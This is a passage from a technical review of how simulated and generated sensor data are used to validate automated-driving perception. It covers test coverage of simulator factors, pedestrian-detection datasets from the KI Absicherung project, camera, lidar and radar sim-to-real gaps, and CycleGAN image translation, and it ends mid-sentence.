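Many LED signals flicker on and off too fast for people to notice, and a camera may capture one while it is off. The simulator in this example draws every signal as steadily lit. Flicker isn't among the eight factors, so the reported coverage stays at 100%.

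Adding flicker as a ninth factor with four values, one for a steady lamp and three for different flicker rates, raises the number of pairs to 576. The 32 existing tests contain the original 448, plus 32 that combine a steady lamp with a value of another factor. Coverage falls to 480 out of 576, or 83%, although neither the tests nor the detector has changed. Even 83% overstates how much the tests cover, because they contain no flicker and three-quarters of all nine-factor combinations include it. More runs of this simulator can't add the missing pairs until someone changes how it models lamps.

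Gladisch and colleagues did a similar exercise with their own tools, using a model of roads and lanes with 15 factors. Their 420 tests covered all 6,604 pairs. They then added road friction, with four values. Every earlier test had implicitly used normal friction, because nobody had identified friction as something to vary. The old tests covered about 95% of the 7,088 pairs in the new model, and the team needed 63 more tests to cover the rest.

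In both cases, the developer measured coverage of the generator, meaning how fully the tests included what the simulator can vary. A developer can calculate this exactly because the simulator's settings are a finite list. The coverage premise is about coverage of the world, meaning how fully the tests included the conditions that occur on the road and affect the perception model. Nobody has a complete list of those conditions, so developers can only estimate this coverage, using observations from outside the simulator.

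*CIT4DNN* uses a generative network instead of a simulator. It applies combinatorial testing to the network's latent space, the internal numbers from which it produces images. This can give a more varied test set without anyone having to name the factors. But full coverage would still include only what the network can produce, which depends on the images it learned from.

### What KI Absicherung varied

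The German research project KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") built pedestrian tests along these lines, with 28 partners from industry and research. The Bosch work on pairwise coverage was part of this project. *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024), a dissertation based on research at Intel, describes two of the resulting datasets and the method behind one of them.

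That method starts from a "validation parameter space", a list of everything in a scene that the software, VALERIE, may change. Each entry names a parameter, the object it belongs to, and its minimum and maximum values. For example, a person's position along a line might range from 1.5 to 5.5 metres, in steps of one metre. Other parameters control street width, the time of day, the objects that hide a pedestrian and the properties of the camera. VALERIE builds a random street scene within these limits, renders it, adds simulated lens and sensor effects, and runs the detector on the image. If the detector misses a pedestrian, VALERIE can render the same scene in different light to check whether the light was the cause.

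The VALERIE dataset has 19,266 images in eight sequences. More than half of the images, 10,855, come from one sequence that shows 700 scenes repeatedly under changing light. The number of images is therefore a poor measure of variety. All eight sequences also use the geographical coordinates of Munich, which limits the paths the sun can take across the sky.

The project's larger dataset, SynPeDS, has more than 200,000 images. In the paper *SynPeDS*, which Hagn reprints, Stauner, Blank and colleagues (2022) explain that the partners produced the dataset in nine batches and extended the simulators along the way. The number of pedestrian figures grew from 13 to 89, or 52 without counting changes of clothing. The sixth batch added wet roads and sun glare, the seventh added fog, and the eighth added night scenes under artificial light. A test suite built from the fifth batch could therefore have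 covered everything the generator could produce at that point without including any fog.

For one set of tests, Stauner and colleagues adapted a scenario from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, in which a pedestrian steps out between two parked cars. They varied 13 factors:

- the position of the test car
- the pedestrian's identity, position, posture and orientation
- the type and colour of the first parked car
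- the type, colour and position of the second
- the illumination and the direction and height of the sun

The test suite needed more than 16,000 images to cover every combination of three values. It was unusually thorough, but its listed factors did not include rain, fog or a wet road.

### Which failures appeared, and whether real images confirmed them

Hagn used rendered scenes to test two detectors trained on real photographs. Detectors often miss people who appear tiny or are mostly hidden, so he first trained a small network to predict, from factors such as size, distance, occlusion and contrast, whether a person should be detectable. He then kept only the misses where the network had predicted that the person should be detectable. There were 23 for the detector trained on the CityPersons dataset and 15 for the one trained on EuroCity Persons. These misses involved six rendered people: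 a man in traditional Arab dress, a kneeling woman, a kneeling child, a sitting child and two standing women with unusual gestures.

Hagn attributes these misses to gaps in the real training data, which came from European cities. That is plausible, especially for the kneeling and sitting figures, but six computer models of people are weak evidence. A detector might also miss a figure because the clothing looks unnatural. Testing on photographs of real people in the same clothes and postures would distinguish between the two explanations.

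Smajić (2022) made a broader comparison in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis written with Volkswagen as part of the project. He examined how 21 factors affected six detectors, using 145,518 of the project's synthetic test images and 500 real images from CityPersons. He found that 16 of the factors limited performance in at least one of the two datasets.

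| Effect on synthetic images | Effect on real images | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Occlusion, amount of texture, strength of the pedestrian's outline, shape and height of the box, distance, edges in the background, edges in the whole image |
| Yes | No | Crowding, brightness of the pedestrian |
| Yes | Not checked | Fog, wet road, time of day, type of sky, pedestrian cut off by the edge of the image |
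| No | Yes | Number of visible pixels |

Half of the 16 effects therefore appeared in both datasets. The third row is the most troubling because it covers the kinds of conditions for which developers most want synthetic images, since real ones are scarce. In the synthetic images, dense fog reduced detection by more than 50%, and wet roads reduced the overall score by almost 10%. Smajić could not check either result against CityPersons, which contains only daytime photographs and has no weather labels.

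The agreement in the first row is also weaker than it appears. Smajić retrained the detectors on real images before testing them on CityPersons, so the comparison does not show that one fixed detector fails in the same way on both kinds of data. CityPersons also has no occlusion labels, so he estimated them with a formula derived from the synthetic images. Distance is listed as a confirmed factor, but detection of people close to the camera, whom a car has the least time to avoid, was worse in the synthetic images and best in the real ones.

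When results from the two datasets differ, it is hard to tell which is misleading. The brightest pedestrians were more than 30% harder to detect in the synthetic images, but there was no such effect in CityPersons. Smajić suspects that 500 real images were too few to show the effect reliably, and he keeps brightness on his list of limiting factors. Alternatively, the simulator may have rendered sunlit clothing badly.

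Hagn also made the reverse comparison, using real pedestrians to find gaps in VALERIE. He described each person by factors such as size, occlusion and contrast, reduced these to two dimensions, and drew an outline around the synthetic pedestrians. Real pedestrians outside the outline were cases the simulator had not yet produced. Across the range of outlines he considered reasonable, the number outside fell from 40–70 to 19–35 as he added new sequences. This comes closer to measuring coverage of the world, but only for the factors he chose, so a pedestrian behind spray from a lorry might count as just another person with low contrast.

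### Can a simulator reveal what nobody thought of?

Supporters of systematic variation argue that it finds failures nobody was looking for, and one of Hagn's experiments is good evidence for this. The team placed different objects in front of a pedestrian on a road to see how hiding part of the pedestrian affected two perception models trained on early SynPeDS data. The choice of object made little difference, but both models left out the pedestrian's outstretched arms, and one labelled the road under the pedestrian as pavement. The training images showed pedestrians only on pavements, a flaw unrelated to what the experiment was testing.

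Search can also reach combinations that would be tedious to specify by hand. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) divides an ODD into dimensions, turns combinations of their values into text descriptions, and uses a generative model to produce matching images. The method then looks for groups of images in which the classifier assigns low confidence to the correct class. *Scenic* (2018), which introduces a programming language for describing scenes, reports that a car detector trained on images from random drives through a video game did significantly worse when cars overlapped. The researchers had to suspect that overlap was a problem before they could write the program, so the result is better evidence that this approach can test a suspected weakness than that it can discover a new one.

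A simulator that randomly varies everything it can may cover a factor before anyone lists it, which gives supporters a further argument. In the road friction example, Gladisch and colleagues also tried assigning random friction values to the 420 old tests. In nine out of ten attempts, the tests then covered every pair without additions. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) avoids having to list obstacles by using plain cubes of many sizes and recording whether the car stops safely or crashes. The cubes could cover an unfamiliar object's size, but not properties such as its transparency or reflections.

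Sceptics reply that a simulator contains only what its makers put into it. Randomising friction helps only if the simulator has a friction setting, and randomisation could not have added fog to the early batches of SynPeDS. The world also changes after the list is complete, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* notes, so developers have to keep updating both the ODD description and the tests.

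The two sides are partly talking about different things. Hagn's experiment revealed an unknown failure under conditions the simulator could already produce, namely a person standing on a road with arms spread. The sceptics are concerned with unknown conditions, such as flicker before anyone had modelled it. The evidence supports using search to find unknown failures under conditions the simulator can produce. It gives no reason to expect search to find unknown conditions, except where a generative network happens to have learned the condition from real images.

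Searching real recordings for missing conditions doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* searches real driving images for groups on which a model performs poorly. It uses other AI models to label the images, then looks for combinations of labels with many errors. People choose the dimensions beforehand, so if flicker is not one of them, failures caused by flicker will be spread across other groups, such as "night" or "city centre".

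Recordings from vehicles in use can avoid this problem because the search can start from a failure instead of a list. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which a company flags wrong predictions from its fleet, corrects the labels, retrains the model and returns it to the fleet. They report that Tesla has collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving for this purpose. Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles and feeds those cases into a simulator.

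This is the strongest practical answer to the sceptics, although the flywheel is meant to improve the model, not to extend a list of test parameters. Retraining on a flagged image may correct that error without anyone asking what the failures have in common. The method also depends on detecting the error. If the camera misses a pedestrian on the far pavement and neither the driver nor another sensor reacts, the recording may never be flagged.

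A failure that engineers cannot reproduce in simulation is especially useful for finding gaps in coverage. Suppose a car misreads a flickering signal, but the detector reads it correctly when the team rebuilds the scene in a simulator whose lamps are always steady. If every listed factor matches the recording and the failure still disappears, then probably either the simulator renders one of those factors badly or the list is missing a factor.

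## Where simulated cameras, lidars and radars differ from real ones

In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) treat a difference between a detector's results on real and simulated images as a sign that the simulation fails to model something in either the 3D scene or the camera. To find out which, engineers have to follow the signal from the street through the sensor to the perception model.

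### From object lists to ray tracing

Suppose a car is parked 30 metres ahead. The simulator stores its exact position, and sensor models differ in how they use it.

The simplest sensor model outputs each car as an entry in an object list, which bypasses both the sensor and the perception model. An ideal sensor model produces measurements, but without errors. The ideal radar model in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) distributes detections around the outline of every car in the field of view. A tracking algorithm can process these points, but the model never misses a car within range or reports one that isn't there.

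A statistical model learns from recordings how a sensor's measurements scatter around a known object, then draws random measurements from that distribution. It runs quickly and needs no information about paint or metal. But it can reproduce only what the recordings contained. A model built from recordings of single cars on an open test track has no basis for predicting radar measurements next to a steel guardrail.

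Ray tracing computes a measurement by following paths from the sensor to the surrounding surfaces and back, so the result depends on an object's shape and material and on anything blocking it. Many simulators use ray casting, a version that needs less computation, in which each ray stops at the first surface it hits. *NIDAR* (2026) notes that simulators based on graphics engines produce lidar data this way and only partly model noise and lost measurements. One of them is CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many of the studies below use.

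The most detailed models also simulate what happens inside the sensor. *VIVID* (Aust, Amano and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from a German-Japanese research project, describes a lidar model that calculates how many photons arrive over time, converts them into a current and then a voltage, and derives the distance from that voltage. Such a model can reproduce errors that arise in the electronics, but it needs realistic values for every component.

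### What happens to light inside a camera

A typical renderer computes the light that reaches the virtual camera and converts it almost directly into red, green and blue pixel values. In a real camera, the signal goes through several more stages, each of which can cause perception errors that a test on clean renders would not reveal.

| Stage | What a typical renderer leaves out | Perception error that can follow on the road |
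|---|---|---|
| Light | Lamps that pulse, and the full spectrum behind each colour | The model reads a lit signal as off or mistakes its colour |
| Lens | Blur, coloured fringes, flare, dirt and raindrops | It misses a distant pedestrian, or one beside a glaring headlight |
| Colour filter | Each pixel measures one colour, and software estimates the rest | It misjudges the colour of a small, distant signal |
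| Pixel | Random noise from the light and the electronics | It misses a person in dark clothes at night |
| Exposure merging | Movement between the exposures that the camera combines | It draws a box around a doubled outline |
| Rolling shutter | The delay between reading the first and last rows | It misjudges the shape or position of a crossing car |
| Image processor | The manufacturer's noise removal, sharpening and brightness curve | It misses a faint outline that the processor has smoothed away |
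| Compression | Loss of fine detail when software shrinks the image data | It misses small or low-contrast objects |

A single exposure cannot capture both the brightest and darkest parts of a street at night. *Neural Network Generalization* (2019) simulates an automotive image sensor with a linear dynamic range of 55 decibels, so the strongest signal it can record is about 560 times the weakest. The brightness of a headlight and a pedestrian's dark coat can differ by far more than that. A high-dynamic-range camera therefore combines a long exposure for the coat with a short one for the headlight. If the pedestrian moves between exposures, the two outlines don't match. Combining exposures also changes the noise, so *AdaptiveAE* (2025) models noise from photons, readout and digital conversion separately from motion blur.

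A rolling-shutter camera reads the image row by row. If the readout takes 20 milliseconds, a car crossing at 15 metres per second moves 30 centimetres between the first row and the last, so its vertical edges appear slanted.

Some simulators include many of these effects. *ISETHDR* (2024) traces light with full spectra through night-time driving scenes to evaluate high-dynamic-range sensors, and also proposes the scenes for work on lens flare. The image processor is harder to imitate because manufacturers usually keep its workings secret. *RAWild* (2026) reports that differences in bit depth, spectral response and exposure prevent a single detector from working equally well across real cameras, so simulating a generic camera is not enough.

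### Dark pixels and pulsed lamps

A camera pixel counts electrons that incoming light releases. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects *N* electrons on average fluctuates by about the square root of *N* from one exposure to the next. Engineers call this shot noise. The ratio of signal to noise (SNR) is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}.$$

A dark pixel that collects 100 electrons has shot noise of 10 electrons and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, while a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has shot noise of 100 electrons and a ratio of 100.

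Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 10% brighter than the asphalt behind it. In daylight the difference is 1,000 electrons, ten times the noise. At night it is 10 electrons, no more than the noise in a single pixel. A detector can recover some of the outline by combining many pixels, but it has much less information than in daylight. A noise-free render shows the same 10% contrast in both cases, and brightening the night image for display does not change it.

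The electronics make dark pixels worse still. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) adds two further sources to its camera model: dark current, which releases electrons even without light, and readout noise. If dark current contributes 20 electrons and readout noise is 5, the ratio for the dark pixel becomes

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100 + 20 + 5^2}} \approx 8.3,$$

while the ratio for the bright pixel stays at almost 100.

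*A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (2026) provides evidence that realistic sensor noise matters for perception, although it studied a camera that counts single photons, not an automotive one. Training on images with a full model of sensor noise, rather than shot noise alone, raised accuracy on real images by 11 percentage points at the brightest of three light levels, 28 at the next and 56 at the darkest. Most of the improvement came from modelling false counts that occur without light. The pattern of these counts across the sensor also mattered, as accuracy at 0.15 lux fell from 94% to 73% when the researchers spread the same average number evenly over all pixels. Adding generic noise to a night render therefore does not necessarily reproduce the camera's output.

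For a pulsed lamp, timing is what counts. A traffic light that pulses at 90 Hz completes a cycle every 11.1 milliseconds. If it shines for 10% of each cycle, a flash of 1.1 milliseconds alternates with 10 milliseconds of darkness. A 1-millisecond exposure misses the light completely if it begins during the first 9 milliseconds of darkness, so the share of dark frames is

$$\frac{9}{11.1} \approx 81\%.$$

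Another 18% of frames capture part of a flash, and only 1% receive light for the whole exposure. These figures assume that exposures fall at random points in the cycle. A camera running at exactly 30 frames per second takes one frame every three cycles, always at the same point, so the light could appear dark in many consecutive frames. Requiring several detections before the car acts, as in Hawkins' traffic sign example, gives little protection against that.

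### Which camera effects change detection results

Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, tested five camera effects: coloured fringes (chromatic aberration), blur, exposure, noise and colour shift. They used two sets of rendered street scenes, one from Virtual KITTI, which imitates the KITTI collection of real driving images, and one from the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. They trained one car detector on the clean renders and another on the same renders plus an altered copy of each, with random amounts of all five effects. The team then tested both detectors on 1,480 real KITTI images.

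| Training images | AP without camera effects | AP with camera effects |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI, 2,975 images | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Virtual KITTI, about 21,000 images | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| *Grand Theft Auto*, 2,975 images | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| *Grand Theft Auto*, about 21,000 images | 49.8% | 55.9% |

For both sources, training on 2,975 images with camera effects worked better than training on 21,000 without them, so the improvement can't be due only to the altered copies doubling the number of training images. Each effect also helped on its own. Coloured fringes brought the largest gain on Virtual KITTI, 6.5 points, and blur brought the largest on *Grand Theft Auto*, 2.3 points. Exposure brought the smallest gain on both.

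It is less clear whether the detectors benefited from realism or just from variety. Carlson and colleagues tried increasingly wide ranges for each effect and kept those that gave the best detection scores and still looked realistic, rather than matching measurements of KITTI's camera. Random noise, which adds variety but little physical realism, lowered the score by 1.3 points on Virtual KITTI and raised it by 2.2 on *Grand Theft Auto*.

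Carlson and colleagues trained on renders and tested on real photographs, whereas a manufacturer typically wants to test a detector trained on real photographs in a simulator. Their results show that these five effects can change what a detector learns, but not how much a test on clean renders would overstate a finished detector's performance. The team did not test flare, dirt, exposure merging, rolling shutters, pulsed lamps or compression, so the argument here for those effects rests on how cameras work, not on measured changes in detection.

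Two newer studies compare real and simulated input more directly, but neither isolates the effect of the camera. One of them, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), found large perception gaps in pure simulation, especially for camera images, and linked them to driving failures. A mixed-reality set-up came closer to real input for both camera and lidar. But obstacles were typically only 40 to 120 centimetres away, so the size of the gap may not be the same on a road.

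*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) used a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real place, to recreate recorded driving scenes. On the recreated frames, detectors trained on real data reached only 47.5–57.6% of their mAP on the originals. Training on real data and testing on simulated data is the right setup for a safety test, but misplaced objects account for some of the loss. Detections were scored against the original labels, and the boxes of the simulated objects overlapped those of the real ones with an IoU of only about 0.59, so a detector could locate a simulated car perfectly and still lose points.

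### Lidar beams and where they land

A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) criticises general-purpose robotics simulators for treating lidars as noiseless range-finders. They model a pulse as an infinitely thin line that hits one surface and gives the exact distance to it.

A real lidar beam spreads as it travels. One that widens by 3 milliradians is 0.3 metres across after 100 metres, so a single pulse can hit both the edge of a pedestrian and a van parked behind, producing two reflections. Depending on the sensor and the gap between the two surfaces, the sensor may report both, only the stronger reflection, or a distance in between. The object detector may then receive a blurred outline that merges the pedestrian with the van, where the simulator would have produced a clean edge.

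CARLA spaces lidar beams evenly between the top and bottom of the field of view, but many real sensors concentrate them near the horizon. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues, 2026) examines a RoboSense sensor with 128 beams, 104 of which lie 0.1 degrees apart in a band of about 10 degrees. If all 128 were spread evenly over the full 40-degree field of view, they would be 0.31 degrees apart. The sensor would then record about 6 rows of points instead of 19 on a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away, although both beam layouts match the main figures on its datasheet.

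Degenstein and colleagues recorded a pedestrian and a car moving away from a stationary lidar, then repeated the scene in the CARLA simulator. They compared the number of real and simulated lidar points on the object in each one-metre band of distance.

| CARLA setting | Average error, pedestrian | Average error, car |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet values, even spacing | 79% | 73% |
| Central band only, even spacing | 44% | 34% |
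| The sensor's real beam angles | 44% | 29% |

(The paper reports a similarity score, which is one minus this error.) Correcting the beam angles removed much, but far from all, of the error. The simulated pedestrian still received fewer points than the real one, perhaps because their shapes differed. The comparison uses one run for each setting and type of object, and it does not test whether the missing points would change a detector's output.

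### Lost returns, glare and weather

Some lidar pulses never return to the sensor because glass can let the beam through or reflect it away, and dark tyres absorb much of it. *DRUM* (2026) notes that real scans often have gaps around car windows. A simulator that treats every surface as a good reflector fills in these gaps, so its scans show a more complete car than a real sensor would.

Lidars also record the intensity of each reflection, which helps to distinguish, for example, a reflective sign from a wall. Simulating intensity requires modeling how each material reflects the laser's wavelength at different angles. Several lidar studies, including the two discussed in the next part, leave intensity out, so their results do not apply directly to detectors that use it.

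Road signs and number plates can cause the opposite problem by reflecting too much light. Jungerman and colleagues model a type of lidar that detects single photons. After its detector registers a photon, it briefly cannot detect another. A very bright reflection triggers the detector early and the later photons are missed, so the object appears closer than it is. Light also scatters inside the housing and reaches neighbouring pixels, creating ghost points around the sign that a car might brake for.

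The team fitted its model to a commercial sensor of this type and recreated a laboratory scene with a reflective sign. Modelling these effects reduced the error in simulated distance by about 1.5 metres and reproduced the ghost points. The comparison covers one device in a few scenes. The team also converted a CARLA driving scene into single-photon data, in which a pedestrian's sideways movement during the measurement caused distance errors of more than 3 metres. This error has so far been seen only in simulation, but an ordinary CARLA lidar would not have produced it.

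Rain, fog and spray scatter laser light back to the sensor and weaken the reflections from objects behind them. A detector may mistake a dense cloud of spray for an obstacle or fail to detect the car producing it. Jungerman and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can't directly reproduce complex weather, because it renders a clean scene before applying the sensor model. Aust and colleagues generate individual raindrops and calculate how much light or radio energy each one scatters and absorbs. They based the drop sizes on measurements in a Japanese rain hall about 18 metres high. Both halves of the project also studied spray from wheels, but that work was still in progress at the end of 2023.

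### How far lidar detectors notice the difference

Early comparisons of simulated and real lidar data did not separate the effect of the sensor model from the effect of the scenes. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which detectors trained in CARLA reached up to 87% mAP on CARLA data but at most 19% on real data from KITTI. The streets and traffic also differed between the two datasets, so nobody could tell how much of the drop came from the sensor model.

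Huch and colleagues removed most of that uncertainty with recordings from a race between self-driving cars in Las Vegas. Satellite positioning gave the location of every car, and the team replayed the same laps in a simulator. They used 6,000 real and 6,000 simulated scans and trained each detector five times. These are the average AP scores for the better detector on real data, at a strict IoU threshold of 0.7.

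| | Tested on real scans | Tested on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on real scans** | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| **Trained on simulated scans** | 38.2% | 96.8% |

The left column shows the paper's main result: training on simulated scans instead of real ones lowered the detector's score on the real track by about 14 points. The top row matters more for safety validation. The same real-trained detector scored more than 10 points higher in simulation than in reality, even though the cars were in the same places. Huch and colleagues attribute this to cleaner and denser points on the simulated cars, especially far away. A developer relying on the simulated test would have overestimated how well the detector performed on the real track.

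Part of that difference comes from the labels. The positioning data and the lidar were not synchronised, and in one frame the real car's points were about 0.8 metres from its label. For a car 4.88 metres long, such a shift along its length reduces the IoU of an otherwise perfect detection to 0.72, which barely passes. These errors were more common at long range, where the detector trained and tested on real scans scored 16%, compared with 90% at close range. The score on real scans may therefore understate how well the detector worked, and the simulator's advantage may be smaller than 10 points.

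The team also tried to identify which sensor effects mattered. Adding random distance errors of about 2 centimetres to the simulated training scans raised the score on real scans from 38.2% to 41.6%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Removing a random 20% of the points did not help, but real lost returns cluster on dark tyres and surfaces that the beam hits at a shallow angle, so this experiment does not rule out an effect from lost returns. The study also covered only one model of car on a racetrack, so it provides no evidence about pedestrians.

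In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, Chen and Kuo (2026) studied the detection of ordinary road users with roadside lidars. For a public challenge, they trained detectors only on digital twins of two junctions, in Hannover and Los Angeles, and tested them on real scans. The simulated cars in the Hannover twin were too small, at 3.4 by 1.4 metres, whereas the points on real cars spanned 4.0 by 1.8 metres. The simulated cars also had about half as many points at the same distance. When Chen and Kuo corrected both size and density, AP for cars rose from about 0.56 to 0.63 in each of three detectors. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two corrections from each other or from the extra training the detectors received.

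The objects missing from the twins may matter even more for validation. Neither twin contained walking pedestrians, so the team had to create them. In the Los Angeles recordings, two-thirds of the detector's confident pedestrian boxes were on things like bollards, bins, shrubs and parked bicycles. The Los Angeles twin had no such objects, so a test in it would have missed the main source of false detections, however accurate its lidar model was.

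### Radar ghosts and fine surface detail

Car radars commonly operate at 77 GHz, where radio waves are about 4 millimetres long. Metal surfaces can reflect these waves like mirrors, and roughness far too fine to appear in a typical 3D model can determine whether a surface reflects them in one direction or scatters them.

Suppose a guardrail runs 3 metres to the side of both the radar and a car 30 metres ahead. The radar can detect the car directly and also by reflection in the rail, which makes a second car appear 6 metres to the side and 30.6 metres away. If the perception model treats this ghost as real, it may report a vehicle beyond the rail, or in a neighbouring lane if the reflecting surface is a lorry. A ray caster that stops at the first surface each ray hits can't produce the ghost. Aust and colleagues note that even an empty motorway, an easy scene for a planner, can be hard to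 simulate for radar because of reflections from guardrails and the ground.

Transmissions from other cars' radars can raise the background noise enough to hide the weak reflection from a pedestrian. A simulation with only one active radar does not include this interference.

Ngo and colleagues, two of whom worked at Bosch, compared their ideal, statistical and ray-tracing radar models with real drives on a proving ground. They recorded every vehicle's position accurately so that they could replay the drives in simulation. They then fed the real and simulated radar points into the same tracking algorithm, which they had set up for real radar. This makes the experiment closer to a safety test than experiments that train on synthetic data.

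In one scenario, a car drove a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar. Of the three simulated radar models, the ideal model produced the points furthest from the real ones. Yet the tracker's boxes for that model overlapped best with its boxes for the real radar, with an IoU of 0.55 compared with about 0.35 for the other two models. A team that checked only the boxes would have preferred the least realistic model, so agreement between outputs, the weaker reading of the fidelity premise, may not be enough.

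The ray-tracing model had the smallest overall gap in almost all of the eight scenarios, but the statistical model was closest to reality when several cars crossed in front of the radar. All three models did worse with several vehicles than with one. Ngo and colleagues think this is probably because the models left out radar signals that bounce between objects, but they did not test this by adding them. The overall gap gives equal weight to the radar points and the tracking results, a choice the team wanted to examine further.

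Later radar simulators are more elaborate, but the newest comparisons don't show how detection on the road would change. *RadarTwin* (2026) reproduced the paths of moving objects in indoor tests and correctly ranked materials by the strength of their reflections. Real recordings had more clutter from unmodelled fittings, and a filled bottle reflected more strongly than its simulated counterpart because of the liquid inside. On the road, cargo behind a plastic panel might cause a similar difference. *RLM* (2025) trains a model on about 880,000 simulated radar frames from CARLA, then tests it on real automotive recordings. This can show whether the simulated frames are useful for training, but a good result would not establish that failures in simulation match those on the road.

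The physical differences in ghosts, interference and surface detail are well understood, but these studies do not measure how much each one alone changes detection. Jungerman and colleagues add that diffraction, the bending of waves around edges, is difficult to model with ray tracing, which is one reason their simulator does not yet include radar.

### Simulation, test bench and road in the VIVID project

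VIVID combined two national projects, VIVALDI in Germany and DIVP in Japan, and covered cameras, lidars and radars. Its procedure was to check each model in the laboratory, then on a proving ground, and finally in traffic, moving on only after the previous stage succeeded. The white paper reports separate comparisons, which support different conclusions, rather than following a single scene through simulation, an over-the-air test and a road test.

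In an over-the-air test, a real radar faces an antenna that sends it artificial echoes. Aust and colleagues simulated a car 30 metres ahead in this way and compared the result with a pure simulation. The real radar found the car at the right distance, but with much more noise and a different signal strength than the simulation. Some of the noise came from the test equipment. The radar picked up the antenna, and the equipment added artificial noise to keep the radar from falsely detecting a blockage. An over-the-air test therefore includes real hardware but adds errors that would not occur on a road.

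The project compared simulated lidar scans with real ones recorded during a drive on a Japanese proving ground. The number of points on the target vehicle differed by 8.8% on average and their mean intensity by 8.9%. These errors are small compared with those in the CARLA study by Degenstein and colleagues, but the two studies used different sensors and scenes. Aust and colleagues also ran a detector on both kinds of scan, but they describe its results only in general terms, so we can't tell how the 8.8% difference affects the number of missed vehicles.

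The camera model matched the brightness of real images to within about 20%. Aust and colleagues consider a closer match unrealistic because repeated outdoor measurements also varied by 20%. That tolerance is wide enough to reverse the contrast between a pedestrian's coat and the road at night. If the coat is 10% brighter than the road, a render that makes the coat 10% too dark and the road 10% too bright is within tolerance but shows the coat as darker than the road. The project also checked a case on a public road in which sunlight made a traffic signal unrecognisable, and the recognition software failed on both the real and the virtual image. This supports using the simulator to search for that kind of failure, but one matching failure is not enough to estimate how often real and virtual results would disagree.

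Larger comparisons are now possible. *DrivIng* (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides camera and lidar recordings from an 18-kilometre route in daylight, at dusk and at night, together with a CARLA twin of the whole route. The twin can place every recorded road user at its original position in each of about 63,000 frames. Researchers could run the same detector, trained on real data, on both versions and count the road users it misses in only one. The paper reports benchmark results only for the real recordings. Any comparison would also have to account for differences between the real and simulated vehicles, because the twin replaces each vehicle with the closest match from CARLA's limited catalogue.

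## Translated, generated and reconstructed images

A neural network can learn from recordings how a wet street at night looks through a particular camera, including effects that nobody thought to model in a simulator. But the images it produces only resemble its training images, so the developer has to check whether they match their labels.

### How unpaired translation works

A network could learn to turn day images into night images most easily from pairs showing the same scene at both times, but fleets have few such pairs because traffic never repeats exactly. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only a set of day images and an unrelated set of night images.

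CycleGAN trains four networks together. Generator *G* turns day images into night images, and generator *F* turns night images into day images. Discriminator $D_Y$ estimates how likely a night image is to be a real photograph, and $D_X$ does the same for day images. Training repeats these steps:

1. *G* turns a day image *x* into a night image *G*(*x*).
2. The training algorithm adjusts $D_Y$ to get better at telling *G*(*x*) from a real night image *y*.
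3. It adjusts *G* so that $D_Y$ more often mistakes the output for a real photograph.
4. *F* turns *G*(*x*) back into a day image, and the algorithm adjusts both generators to bring the result closer to *x*.
5. The same happens in the other direction, starting from a night image.

Steps 2 and 3 use the adversarial loss, in which $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN}(G, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(G(x)))]$$

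The discriminator is trained to make this number large and the generator to make it small. Step 4 uses the cycle-consistency loss, which adds up the absolute pixel differences after a round trip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1\big]$$

The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses, one for each direction, and the cycle loss, which Zhu and colleagues weighted by 10.

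Neither loss directly measures whether a translated image keeps its pedestrians or any other content. The adversarial loss compares translated images with night images as a group, and Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many mappings would produce the same overall distribution. The cycle loss only requires *F* to undo whatever *G* did, so *G* can swap two things and *F* can swap them back. When the team translated street photographs into maps of object classes, the network sometimes exchanged the labels for trees and buildings. It also often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, which satisfied both losses equally well. An extra loss that discourages changes to images already in the target style helped preserve the colours.

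The CycleGAN team also measured how much content survived translation. They generated street photographs from the class maps of Cityscapes and ran an existing segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on the results. The network recovered the correct class for 52% of pixels in CycleGAN's images and 71% in images from a method trained on matched pairs. The average IoU per class was only 0.11 for CycleGAN and 0.18 for the paired method. The gap between the two measures suggests that large areas such as road survived much better than small or rare objects such as pedestrians.

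### How a pedestrian can disappear

Suppose that 30% of a fleet's day images contain a pedestrian but only 10% of its night images do, because fewer people are out at night. Of 1,000 day images, 300 then show a pedestrian. A translator that matches the night images exactly will produce only 100 images with a pedestrian, so it must remove pedestrians from at least

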